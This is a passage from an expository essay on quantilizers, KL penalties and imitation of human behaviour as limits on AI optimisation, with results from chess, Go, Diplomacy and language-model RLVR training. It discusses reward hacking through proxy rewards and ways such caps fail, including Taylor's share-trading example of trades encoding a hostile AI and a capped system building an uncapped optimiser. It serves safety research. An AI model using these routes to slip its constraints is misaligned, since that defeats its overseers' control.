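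The outcome depends on whether the proxy reward ranks the success or the disaster higher. Suppose each has a reference probability of one in a million and the disaster scores slightly higher, as cheating often does. With q at two in a million, the quantilizer is equally likely to succeed or cause the disaster. Lowering q to one in a million makes it cause the disaster every time. If the success scored higher, the lower q would be perfectly safe, but designers who could rely on the proxy to rank successes above disasters could use a plain maximiser.

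This trade-off can be avoided if success is much more common than disaster. If people succeed one time in a thousand and cause a disaster one time in a billion, setting q to one in a thousand keeps the chance of disaster to at most one in a million. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove a result of this kind for an agent that moves between states, some of which have a false observed reward. The agent wanders at random until it has seen every state, picks one at random from those with a high observed reward, and stays there. If only a small fraction of the states have false rewards, its average true reward over time is only slightly below the best possible.

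*Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the same point with a heap of apples, one of them rotten. A random pick is probably fine, but a search for the most extreme apple might turn up only bad ones. It also warns that tightening q can seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. The table illustrates this. Suppose the highest-scoring action is a disaster with a reference probability of one in a million. Tightening q from 1% to 0.01% raises average quality from 2.67 to 3.96 standard deviations and the chance of disaster from one in 10,000 decisions to one in 100. Operators who tune q by watching ordinary results would probably see only the improvement. Tightening q another hundredfold makes the disaster certain.

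Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, are more hopeful that a good setting exists. They study agents that pursue a fixed proxy reward based on outcomes, and give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe even though random or simple behaviour is safe. They also prove that limiting capability by the right amount averts the catastrophe and produces valuable results. In one of their examples, a coding agent for an electricity grid would struggle to get a single change accepted if it acted at random, let alone bring down the grid. There can therefore be a middle range in which an agent is competent enough to help but not to do great harm. An operator would still have to find that range, though, and a quantilizer has one only if good actions are more common than terrible ones among the people it imitates.

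Taylor's paper proposes targeted impact as a possible improvement. According to MIRI, this would require low impact only within a restricted domain, so that the system could get more of the benefit of maximising without a proportional rise in cost. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* reports finding no source for this advantage, since the condition seemed to lead back to the same algorithm. A reader replied to the essay that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that do not start from a model of human behaviour, on tasks that need little filtering. This defence is reasonable, but it gives up on the tasks for which people most want superhuman systems.

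### When quantilizing beats both imitation and optimisation

The cost guarantee assumes that the proxy reward leaves out only harms. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers a proxy that may also leave out benefits. In this set-up, true performance is the sum of an explicit reward, which the designers wrote down and which serves as the proxy, and an implicit reward, which they did not write down. Nobody knows the implicit reward, but Carey assumes that the demonstrators respect it well enough for their average implicit reward to be at least −k. He reasons that a good teacher will demonstrate anything the instructions leave out.

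A strategy's guarantee is its average performance under the worst implicit reward that fits this condition. Carey calls finding the strategy with the best guarantee a robust reward problem. The solution depends on how good or bad the implicit reward can get.

| Range of the implicit reward | Strategy with the best guarantee | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Never above 0, no lower limit | Quantilizer | Its own average explicit reward, minus k/q |
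| Never below −c, no upper limit | Optimiser or imitator, whichever guarantees more | Highest explicit reward minus c, or demonstrators' average minus k |
| No limit either way | Imitator | Demonstrators' average minus k |

The first row is Taylor's original case, and Carey extends it to implicit rewards with a positive upper limit. In that case, if the explicit reward is normally distributed among the demonstrators and k is a tenth of its standard deviation, the best q is about 18%, which guarantees a result 0.9 standard deviations above the demonstrators' average explicit reward. If k is a hundredth, the best q is 2.6% and the guarantee is 1.94 standard deviations. If k is a thousandth, they are 0.3% and 2.72. Cleaner demonstrations therefore allow much harder selection (a smaller q), but selecting too hard ruins the guarantee. With k at a hundredth and q at 0.1%, the quantilizer could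 end up 6.6 standard deviations below the demonstrators' average.

In the second row, the worst possible loss is limited, as in a game where a player can lose only the stake. Carey's proof splits any strategy into a part that copies the demonstrators and a remainder, and assumes that the remainder always incurs the maximum loss c. The strategy's guarantee is then at best a weighted average of the imitator's and the optimiser's, so one of those two is always at least as good as a compromise between them.

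The third row is the most troubling for long-term, open-ended tasks. Any policy that differs from the demonstrators' must take some actions more often and others less often. The actions it takes more often might carry a huge hidden harm, and those it takes less often a huge hidden benefit. These cancelled out when the demonstrators did both, but the new policy gets more of the harm and less of the benefit. MIRI reports a similar weakness from Taylor's paper, that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility. If half of people's everyday choices turn out wonderfully and half terribly through long chains of consequences, even a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might keep only the terrible half. Pure imitation remains safe in this sense, but it can outperform people mainly by working faster.

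Quantilizing therefore suits tasks that meet four conditions. A result somewhat better than people's must be good enough. People's ordinary behaviour must reflect whatever the designers left out of the reward, and it must not bring large unnoticed benefits that the system could drop. The proxy reward must also rise steeply enough among fairly common actions, because otherwise imitation gives nearly the same result at less risk. Translating a document or tuning a factory process might qualify, but running a company for ten years probably would not. The guarantee is a worst-case bound, however, and quantilizers beat optimisers in Carey's three simulated tasks even where no guarantee applied.

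Carey also warns against the common shortcut of picking the single action that maximises a weighted sum of reward and similarity to human behaviour. If actions form a continuum, as with the angle of a robot's joint, each exact action has a reference probability of zero. Choosing one with certainty breaks every cap, and the hidden harm can be unlimited, so the system has to randomise to keep the guarantee.

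### Counting the selection in bits

Choosing from the top half of the actions takes one bit of selection, the top 1% takes 6.6 bits, and the top one-millionth takes 20. In general, choosing from the top fraction q takes log₂(1/q) bits. According to one argument against quantilizers, a quantilizer therefore achieves about as much, for any goal, as a perfect optimiser that can output only that many bits, give or take a constant number of bits.

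The proof compares a quantilizer with an optimiser that can write a message of at most n bits, and it does so in both directions. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ such messages, so a reference policy that favours short messages gives the best one a probability of at least 1 in 2ⁿ⁺ᶜ, for some constant c. A quantilizer with q set to that probability never picks anything worse than that message. In the other direction, the optimiser uses a fixed pseudo-random generator that lists actions as if the reference policy had drawn them. About one action in 2ⁿ belongs to the top 1/2ⁿ, so one almost certainly appears within a small multiple of 2ⁿ entries. The optimiser can give its position in about n bits, plus a few more for the instruction to look it up and carry it out.

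This argument against quantilizers is weaker when the reference policy is based on human behaviour. People who accept it conclude that quantilizers fail, because safety researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and were not satisfied with it. But the proof assumes a reference policy that favours short programs, and an environment in which a short message can set off something elaborate. A policy based on human behaviour gives very little probability to a short program that no person would write. The second direction of the proof also needs a short description of the reference policy, and a program that imitates people is enormous. This adds a constant so large compared with 6.6 bits of selection that little of the equivalence remains. With a human reference policy, any safety comes mainly from the list of actions the system chooses from, and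 limiting the bits used to choose adds little.

The count in bits is more useful for estimating how much compute is needed. Each extra bit of selection doubles the number of samples a simple quantilizer must draw, so 20 bits require about a million samples. For this reason, *Quantilizers and Generative Models* expresses doubt that the method could compete with training a larger model for longer.

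### From one choice to a hundred

Most useful tasks involve many choices in a row. A system that picks from the top 1% of human choices at each of 100 steps diverges from human behaviour by 4.6 nats a step, or 460 nats in all. No person would ever produce such a sequence. The guarantee caps the rise in hidden harm at 100-fold per step, which multiplies to 10²⁰⁰-fold over the whole task and makes the guarantee worthless.

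To keep the cap for the whole sequence at 100, the system could apply a much milder rule that discards only the worst 4.5% of actions at each step, since 0.955^100 is about 0.01. Alternatively, it could rank complete 100-step plans and pick from the top 1%. Suppose the quality of each step is independent and normally distributed, and the total score is the sum. The options then compare as follows, with gains in standard deviations of the demonstrators' total scores.

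| What the system picks from | Gain in total score | Cap on the whole sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% at each step | 27 | 10²⁰⁰ |
| Top 95.5% at each step | 1.0 | 100 |
| Top 1% of complete plans | 2.7 | 100 |

Over a long task, a guarantee that covers the whole sequence removes about nine-tenths of the possible improvement, even when the system applies it as efficiently as possible. For a single choice, the same cap removed only 12% of the improvement that a KL budget would allow. Ranking complete plans also requires the system to predict how each plan will turn out, which is harder than judging the next step.

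KL budgets accumulate as caps do, but by addition instead of multiplication. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses this to keep a passage's total KL within a budget set by the user. It generates text with a capable language model that may have memorised copyrighted books, and keeps the output close to that of a weaker model trained only on openly licensed text. The method divides the budget evenly among the tokens and carries forward whatever earlier tokens did not use, which helps because the two models agree closely on some tokens and differ sharply on others. It closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the two models while staying nearly as fluent and factually accurate as the capable one. The researchers also prove a version of the guarantee that, like a quantilizer, limits the largest log-ratio instead of the average.

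A limit on total divergence is well suited to preventing copying, because each token of a verbatim passage counts towards it. But a limit set for hundreds of tokens could easily allow a harm that requires only one unusual step.

### When hidden costs add up, and when they don't

Taylor works through the smallest case, which has two games. In each game the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount, and the reference policy picks uniformly from that range. If q is one-eighth, an agent that quantilizes each game separately always picks two numbers above 0.875, while an agent that quantilizes the pair picks from the best eighth of all pairs, those that add up to at least 1.5.

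Now suppose the hidden cost arises only if both numbers are above 0.875. The reference policy picks such a pair one time in 64. The first agent always does, so it multiplies the expected cost by 64, well beyond the promised factor of eight. The second agent does so one time in eight, because such pairs make up an eighth of its options, and so multiplies the expected cost by exactly eight. However, it performs worse than the first agent, with an average total of 1.67 rather than 1.875. The reference policy averages 1.

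Quantilizing each game separately would be fine if hidden costs were additive, meaning that each game had its own cost and the total was their sum. Each game's expected cost would then rise at most eightfold, and so would the total. The same reasoning holds for any number of steps. A system could pick from the top 1% at each of 100 steps and raise the total expected cost at most 100-fold, while gaining the full 27 standard deviations. Most of the conflict between safety and performance over long tasks therefore depends on whether hidden costs are additive.

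Hidden harms are plausibly additive across steps when each step affects different people and has no lasting effect. If a system answers letters from 100 customers who never meet, and the only hidden harm is the offence a careless letter gives, then the total offence is the sum over the letters. Additivity is less plausible for the news site. One lurid headline may do it almost no harm, but a year of them could drive away the readers who trusted it, and that loss can't be attributed to any single day's headline.

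Taylor's example of share trading shows how badly the additive assumption can fail. Every minute an AI system buys or sells one share of Google, and the reference policy does each half the time. Another computer records a 0 for every purchase and a 1 for every sale, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. The system could choose its trades so that the file contains the code of a hostile AI. No single trade becomes more than twice as likely, so under the additive assumption the expected cost at most doubles. But the reference policy would produce that sequence of trades with a probability of only one in 2 to the power of a million. The set-up is deliberately far-fetched, and Taylor suspects that independent quantilizing is usually not dangerous. Still, the example shows that checking each step separately is not enough to prove safety.

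A middle course is to assign hidden harm to the situations a system gets into, and to cap how often it may be in each one compared with the reference policy. For a finite number of situations, an algorithm can find the best policy under such a cap in reasonable (polynomial) time. In the trading example, this would work if the description of a situation included the contents of the file, because the reference policy would practically never produce the hostile program, but the cap would miss the danger completely if the description covered only prices and holdings. Designers would therefore have to know roughly where harm could build up before relying on this method.

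One step can also remove the limit from all the later ones, if the system uses it to build another agent that has no cap. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if doing so would be bizarre under the reference policy. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep the quantilizing rule when it improves itself or builds new agents. The objection seems stronger for a system that does technical work. Engineers write and run optimisation programs all the time, so doing this would not be rare under a reference policy based on their behaviour. A cap that lets the system make an action up to 100 times more likely places no limit on something that people already do one time in 50.

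## How well can a system play while still playing like a human?

Games are useful for checking such calculations against real systems, because ratings measure how well a player performs and online archives hold about a billion human chess games to train an imitator on. In Elo and similar rating systems, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% against them, with a draw counting as half a win.

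### Imitators that beat their demonstrators

An imitator can outplay everyone it learned from if those people make different mistakes. Suppose that in some position 30% of players find the best move and the other 70% split evenly among seven bad ones. A system that always plays the most popular move will then always play the best one, at a KL divergence of ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2 nats, from the human move distribution. But if 40% of players choose the same bad move, the system will play that move every time.

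A setting called temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most likely choices. At temperature 1 it samples moves with the probabilities it has learned, and near temperature 0 it almost always picks the most likely move. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) consider demonstrators who are all equally likely to supply the move in any position. They prove that a perfect imitator at temperature 1 cannot beat the best of these demonstrators, because its average reward is the average of theirs. At a low temperature, the imitator acts somewhat like a majority vote of the demonstrators and can beat all of them.

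The researchers tested this by training language models on the text of games from the chess site Lichess. One model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300 and a third from players up to 1500. The models saw the moves and results, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three levels of strength, and lost any game in which it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached ratings of about 1500. They outperformed the players they had learned from only at low temperatures, and the 1500 model never did.

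Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the 1000 model's chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders, which differ from player to player. The model chose Stockfish's top move 30% of the time, up from 23%, so it was still far from expert play.

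Zhang and colleagues suspect that the 1500 model failed because its demonstrators were too alike. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random errors, but they don't think a 1500 player resembles a 2000 player in the same way. In common positions, they found that the variety of moves fell as the rating limit rose, which supports their explanation, although three models are too few to confirm it. They also caution that a model's ability to remove errors is not evidence that it could find solutions beyond a human expert.

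### Selecting and combining what people know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways an imitator can surpass its demonstrators, one of which is to cancel out their errors by majority vote. The researchers studied all three by training language models on paragraphs about fictional people and places, written by simulated experts who each held some correct and some false beliefs. When 100 experts were each right about 20% of the facts but made independent errors, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

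An imitator can also *select* skills, by answering each question as the people who know the subject would. A model trained on text by lawyers and cryptographers can answer more questions correctly than any of them, if they write mostly about their own fields. In an experiment with enough simulated specialists, the model was almost perfectly accurate even when each specialist knew just 1% of the facts. In principle, selection requires no divergence from the imitator. If lawyers write most of the text about law, the imitator will ordinarily answer a legal question as a lawyer would.

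The remaining possibility is to combine skills, which the researchers tested with questions that needed two facts when no expert knew both. The model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for simple statistical shortcuts. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60% correctly. This case is the most interesting for the argument about capability, because a new combination of familiar steps may be something no person has ever produced. It was also the hardest for the model to learn. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework does not cover skill discovery. It can describe a chess program that combines one player's openings with another's endgames, but not one that finds a principle none of its demonstrators knew.

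### Why imitators of strong players fall short

The Maia chess models, which imitate human players, can end up stronger or weaker than the players they imitate. Each network predicts the moves of players in one rating band without looking ahead. According to *ChessArena* (2025), the model trained on players rated about 1100 has a rating of roughly 1600 on human chess platforms. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that the model trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 falls hundreds of points short of them. It keeps up with them only in very fast games, where people have to rely on intuition. Go programs trained purely on the games of top players have also stayed well below those players' level.

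A likely reason is that strong players calculate. They imagine a move, the reply and their answer to it, and a network that only recognises patterns cannot fully reproduce the moves they choose. If so, adding search should improve predictions most for strong players with plenty of time. Jacob and colleagues found that search raised the share of correctly predicted moves by 0.2 percentage points for players rated 1500 in three-minute games, and by 2.2 points for players rated 1900 in much slower ones.

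Newer work extends the pattern to the strongest players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) takes the 16 moves that Maia-3, a recent imitator, rates most likely, evaluates them with Stockfish, and trains a small network to adjust their probabilities. This raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 60.1% to 66.1% for people rated above 3000 in blitz games, which last a few minutes, but made almost no difference below 2800. In Go, search improved predictions for professionals but not for amateurs, and it helped about as much for professionals in 2014–15 as in 2025. The earlier group played before Go programs surpassed people, so they can't have been repeating moves memorised from such programs.

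A better network improves prediction of ordinary players' moves more than search does. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of human moves without any search. Allie, a model more than four times as large, predicts 55.7% without search and 55.9% with it.

Carlson also found that in the unfiltered Lichess records for ratings above 3000, between 76% and 98% of the data came from declared bots or accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules. An imitator trained on these records would mostly copy chess engines, so keeping a system close to it would not keep the system close to people.

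Even removing errors produces a large divergence over a whole game. The Maia model for 1900-rated players predicts their moves correctly 53% of the time. If its probabilities are accurate, always playing the move it rates most likely produces a divergence of at least 0.63 nats per move, or 25 nats over 40 moves. A system with a budget of 20 nats for the game therefore could not play the most likely human move every time.

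### Search with a pull towards human moves

Jacob and colleagues wanted to make imitators stronger without making them less human, and they used a standard method called Monte Carlo tree search. The program explores possible continuations one at a time and evaluates the positions it reaches. At each point it follows the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · ρ(a) · √N / (n(a) + 1).

Q(a) is the average result found so far for move a, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. ρ(a) is the move's probability under the imitator, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total for all moves. The second term is a bonus that makes the search try likely human moves first. Each move's bonus shrinks as the search tries that move again. When the search ends, the program picks a move with probability proportional to n(a).

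This procedure approximately solves a KL-regularised problem, as Grill and colleagues showed in 2020. It maximises

E[Q] − β · KL(ρ ‖ π), with β roughly equal to c/√N.

A larger c keeps the program closer to human play. More search lets it move further away, because searching four times as much halves the penalty if c stays the same.

This KL term reverses the usual order of the two policies, which in theory matters a great deal for rare moves. Suppose people play a move one time in a million, it is better than every alternative by 0.5, and β is 0.29. Under the usual penalty, the best policy plays it about six times in a million. With the order reversed, the best policy plays it 43% of the time, and would do so practically as often if people played it one time in a trillion. The reversed term heavily penalises a policy for dropping moves that people play, but only mildly for adding moves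 that they almost never play. The difference is smaller in practice because a short search would almost never try such a move. Jacob and colleagues say the exact form was not critical for their purposes, but someone relying on the penalty for safety could not assume that.

In the experiments, the program looked at about 50 positions before each move. The table gives the results for the Maia model of 1900-rated players. Cross-entropy measures how badly the model predicts the players' real moves on average, so lower is better. The last column is the program's score in 1,000 games against Maia without search.

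| c | β | Human moves predicted | Cross-entropy | Score against Maia alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 53.2% | 1.440 | – |
| 10 | 1.43 | 53.6% | 1.429 | 72% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 54.0% | 1.422 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 54.3% | 1.418 | 88% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 53.8% | 1.443 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 52.4% | 1.529 | 94% |

As c falls to 2, the program becomes both stronger and more human. Its 88% score at c = 2 corresponds to a lead of about 350 rating points, and it predicts people better than Maia does on both measures. At c = 1, it names the human move more often than Maia does, but its probabilities as a whole fit human play slightly less well. Lowering c from 2 to 0.5 adds about 145 points but makes the predictions worse than Maia's. The results in Go were similar. At c = 2, search raised correct predictions of professional moves from 57.8% to 58.5%. At c = 1, the program scored 95% against the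 imitator and still predicted moves slightly better than the imitator did.

These results are compatible with the argument that staying close to human play limits capability, because Maia started out much weaker than the people it imitated. Maia does not look ahead as people do, so adding some search makes it both a better model of human play and a stronger player. Search stops providing this joint improvement once the program plays as well as the people it imitates. Jacob and colleagues played no games against people, so nobody knows at which setting, if any, the program reached the level of a 1900-rated player. At low values of c the program predicts human moves less accurately, as would be expected if further gains in strength require moves unlike those people make.

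How often a program correctly predicts the human move is also a poor measure of divergence. A program could agree with people on 54% of moves and play something no person would consider on the other 46%. Cross-entropy is better, since it equals the unpredictability of the human players plus KL(human ‖ program). The drop from 1.440 to 1.418 therefore means that this KL fell by 0.022 nats per move. But KL in this direction again mainly measures whether the program leaves out moves that people play, while a safety budget limits how far it adds moves that they wouldn't. The researchers also had to calculate cross-entropy from a smoothed version of the program's policy, because the version that played the games sometimes gave zero probability to the move a person chose, which would have made the cross-entropy infinite.

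### Games where playing like a human is part of playing well

In chess, a good move is good whether or not people usually play it. Diplomacy is different because a player can rarely win without help from others. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and reveal their orders simultaneously. In the no-press version they cannot talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from the moves.

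For Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues built a search method with the usual KL penalty. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, it predicted human orders as accurately as the human imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much. At β = 0.001, it beat search without any penalty by about 5% and predicted human orders better. A small penalty therefore made the program stronger, perhaps because the other players in these tests were copies of the imitator.

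*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) went further by using the penalty during training. Its agent, Diplodocus, learned by playing against itself, but its calculations penalised every player for departing from a model that imitates humans. The strength of the penalty varied at random, to represent players who follow human habits more or less closely. The researchers then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one AI agent and six people, and nobody knew which player was the agent. An average player would score 14.3%.

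| Agent | How it learned | Elo rank among 43 regular participants | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger range of penalties | 1 | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a wider range, including very weak penalties | 3 | 26% |
| BRBot | Maximising its score against human imitators | 6 | 23% |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 32 | 13% |

Three expert players, who judged the games without knowing which agent was which, each named one of the two versions of Diplodocus as the strongest agent. They also chose one of the two as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. But each agent played only 50 games, and Bakhtin and colleagues say the error margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot.

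DORA's result is more informative. The same method had produced superhuman play in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where there is nobody to cooperate with. In the full game, an agent that trains only against itself can settle on conventions that no human shares, and more training does not necessarily fix this.

Diplodocus itself was hardly constrained when it played. After the first turn, the penalty on its own play was β = 0.0001. At that strength, a gain of 0.14 percentage points in expected score is enough to justify an order with a reference probability of one in a million. Human data had shaped the agent's training, and it expected the other players to behave like people. Its success is therefore evidence that a good model of human behaviour is valuable, but it is little evidence of how well a tightly constrained agent would play.

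The cooperative card game Hanabi gives similar results. Players see everyone's cards except their own and have to communicate through a limited supply of hints. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to work well with a model of human players while penalising it for unusual play. Without the penalty, an agent can learn odd actions that happen to make the model respond well but would confuse a real person. Their agent did better than human experts at playing with a varied group of new human partners. It also did better with expert partners than an agent trained in the usual way, without the penalty.

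The capability a system loses by staying close to human behaviour probably depends on the task. A system that negotiates contracts or runs a team has to act in ways people understand, so a KL penalty may reduce its capability only a little or even improve it. But a system that designs proteins gains nothing from choosing the molecules people would have chosen.

### Superhuman play with and without human games

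AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game became famous because it looked strange. According to *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026), AlphaGo's team put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. Playing such a move with certainty takes 9.2 nats of KL divergence. A budget of 20 nats per game would allow two such moves but leave almost nothing for the smaller improvements a superhuman player makes constantly.

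AlphaGo learned from human games, and its search began with a network that predicted human moves. It was anchored to human play in the same loose way as the programs that Jacob and colleagues tested, but it searched far more. By the formula above, the penalty in a search of 50,000 positions is about 32 times weaker than in a search of 50, if c is the same. The longer search can also reach moves that the short one would never examine. A program can therefore keep an anchor to human play in its design even when that anchor no longer restricts it much.

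AlphaGo Zero, a successor from 2017, learned only by playing against itself. It won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. The two programs also differed in their networks and search methods, so this score does not isolate the effect of human data, but it shows that a program can reach superhuman strength at Go without such data. AlphaZero later repeated this success in chess and other games. Jacob and colleagues note that people often find the moves of such programs hard to understand, even when they can question the program's analysis.

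They also measured how often KataGo, an open-source Go program trained by self-play, agrees with human players. Its networks, which ranged from strong amateur to superhuman level, matched 35% to 43% of human moves, compared with 58% for the imitator. Training without human data therefore made play clearly less human, although even these networks chose the human move fairly often, because both people and programs find some of the same good moves.

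In the video game StarCraft II, human data was more useful. DeepMind's AlphaStar started as an imitator of human players and then improved through self-play, with a KL penalty for departing from the imitator. Jacob and colleagues report that the penalty was meant to help the program explore and to preserve a variety of strategies. StarCraft offers far more possible actions than Go, and a program that began with random play might take a very long time to find a sensible strategy. Staying close to human play helped AlphaStar reach the level of expert players, but this doesn't show that it would help a program go far beyond that level.

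Monroe and colleagues argue that strength and human-like play need not conflict, because their network design improved both. One version became Maia-3, which imitates human players. Another, trained on games that the chess engine Leela had played against itself, made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger and helped it beat Stockfish in several tournaments. But these are separate networks trained on different games, and Monroe and colleagues did not train a single policy both to play like a person and to play better than any person.

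## What happens when language models are trained with a weaker penalty, or none?

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly by human authors, which teaches it to imitate that text. The resulting *base model* is the starting point for reinforcement learning. For years most developers used a KL penalty at this stage. Since 2025 several of them have weakened or dropped it when training models on mathematics and programming, which gives some evidence of how much the penalty limited the models' capability.

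### Answers that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer by comparing the final number with a known solution or running the code on tests. Researchers call training with this check as the reward *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). In GRPO, the most common algorithm, the model writes a group of perhaps 16 answers to a question, each with its reasoning, and the checker marks each one right or wrong. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

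Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that the penalty is usually needed because reward models are unreliable on unfamiliar text, and that a rule-based checker removes this need. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference model during training, so they set β to zero throughout. *DAPO* (2025), which presents a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, adds that a model can diverge far from its starting point as it learns to write long chains of reasoning, so the penalty is unnecessary.

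The argument about checkers holds as long as the checker measures everything that matters. A checker that looks only at the final number gives a lucky guess the same score as a valid derivation, and software tests may miss much of what users want.

### Who keeps the penalty

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a set of experiments on open base models, kept a KL penalty in its training objective, though others had dropped it. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report by Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA, also kept one, with β = 0.0001. The NVIDIA team thinks the case for removing the penalty applies mainly to base models that have not yet learned to reason in writing, whereas they started from a model that already could. In their comparison runs, training without any penalty soon made the model's outputs much less varied, and the small penalty reduced this loss of variety.

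A β of 0.0001 is very weak. By the exponential formula, a correct answer with a reward of 1 would justify up to 10,000 nats of divergence, or about 1.2 nats for every token of an 8,000-token answer. (This is only a rough conversion, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group.)

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used the penalty for only part of a trillion-parameter model's training. In the first stage, they penalised divergence from the base model, for stability. They then had the trained model solve many problems, kept its shortest correct solutions, trimmed them, and taught the original base model to imitate them. When they resumed reinforcement learning from this improved model, they removed the penalty because it "would unnecessarily restrict further exploration".

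Few experiments isolate the effect of the penalty. *DAPO*, which removed it, raised a model's score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students, from 30% with ordinary GRPO to 50%. But the paper attributes the gain to five other changes, added one at a time, and doesn't test the removal of the KL term separately. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares two penalty strengths. A β of 0.001 beat a β of 0.04 by 0.7 to 2.4 points on three of four tasks and scored 0.6 points lower on the fourth. With the stronger penalty, the model also wrote long and often nonsensical answers for about 200 training steps.

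In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for giving a high probability to a reference answer. On tasks without a checker, the models soon almost stopped writing out their reasoning. A KL penalty preserved the reasoning but hurt performance. These experiments are small and limited to particular set-ups, and they suggest that the weak penalties now in use reduce capability modestly at most.

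Even without the penalty, GRPO limits each update by clipping. With the usual setting, once a token's probability has risen from 1% to 1.2%, training stops raising it until the next batch of answers. *DAPO* loosened this limit so that unlikely tokens could rise faster. Because the limit is set relative to the latest version of the model, it restricts how fast the model changes but not how far it can move from the base model.

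### Moving the reference policy

NVIDIA's team found that even with a tiny penalty, the KL term came to dominate the objective over a long training period, and updates shrank. In one run, scores on programming problems suddenly collapsed. To fix this, the team replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the model being trained, restarted the optimiser and continued training. They did this several times over eight runs, usually when scores fell or stopped improving.

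The final model scored 14.7 points higher than the original model on mathematics, 13.9 higher on programming and 54.8 higher on logic puzzles. Some of the puzzle gain came from better formatting, because the original model often ignored the instruction on how to mark its answer. ProRL, a method from an overlapping team, uses the same resets of the reference model. Without these resets, training stalls after a few hundred steps, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

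Under the formula for the best policy, resetting the reference to the newly trained policy after each round has the same effect as weakening the penalty. One round of training multiplies each action's reference probability by exp(r/β), before rescaling, and a second round multiplies by the same factor again. After n rounds the factor is exp(n · r/β), the same as a single round with a penalty of β/n.

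In practice the two methods can give different results. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with a penalty that weakened on this same schedule. Resets did best, followed by the weakening penalty and then a fixed one. The paper attributes the advantage of resets to each one keeping the model close to the good region it has just found.

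In the earlier example, the reference policy chooses an action one time in a million, success earns a reward of 1, and β = 1. After twenty ideal rounds, with the reference reset after each, the model takes that action 99.8% of the time. No round moves the model more than 0.13 nats from its current reference, and the twenty divergences add up to only 0.5 nats, but the final policy is 13.8 nats from the original one. With resets, a KL penalty no longer limits how far a model can go, and a small divergence from the latest reference is almost useless for judging the model's distance from human behaviour.

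NVIDIA's first reference was a small model that had learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning. Even a strong penalty would therefore have kept the new model close to another AI system's way of reasoning rather than a person's.

### What a vanishing penalty selects

When answers are scored only as right or wrong and there is no penalty, all fully correct policies score equally well. Dymetman shows that adding a penalty, however weak, leaves a single best policy. As β approaches zero, this policy approaches the reference model restricted to its correct answers, in their original proportions. In the earlier example with five possible answers, the probabilities of the three correct ones double, to 20%, 44% and 36%.

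The formula sets no ceiling on ability, even though its solution contains nothing that the reference model could not already write. A language model gives every finite text some probability, so the reference model could already write any correct answer that fits within the length limit. The ideal policy would therefore answer correctly every time, even on questions that nobody has been able to answer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) concludes, roughly, that ordinary training can only exploit, preserve or collapse what the base model contains, but the base model contains all of these answers in the sense that it gives each one some probability.

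A model's ability to find correct answers limits how much training can improve it, and removing the penalty does not help it find them. Liu and colleagues point out that training cannot improve a model on a problem it never answers correctly, because there is no reward to learn from. If a model succeeds once in a million attempts and writes 16 answers per group, only about one group in 62,500 will contain a success.

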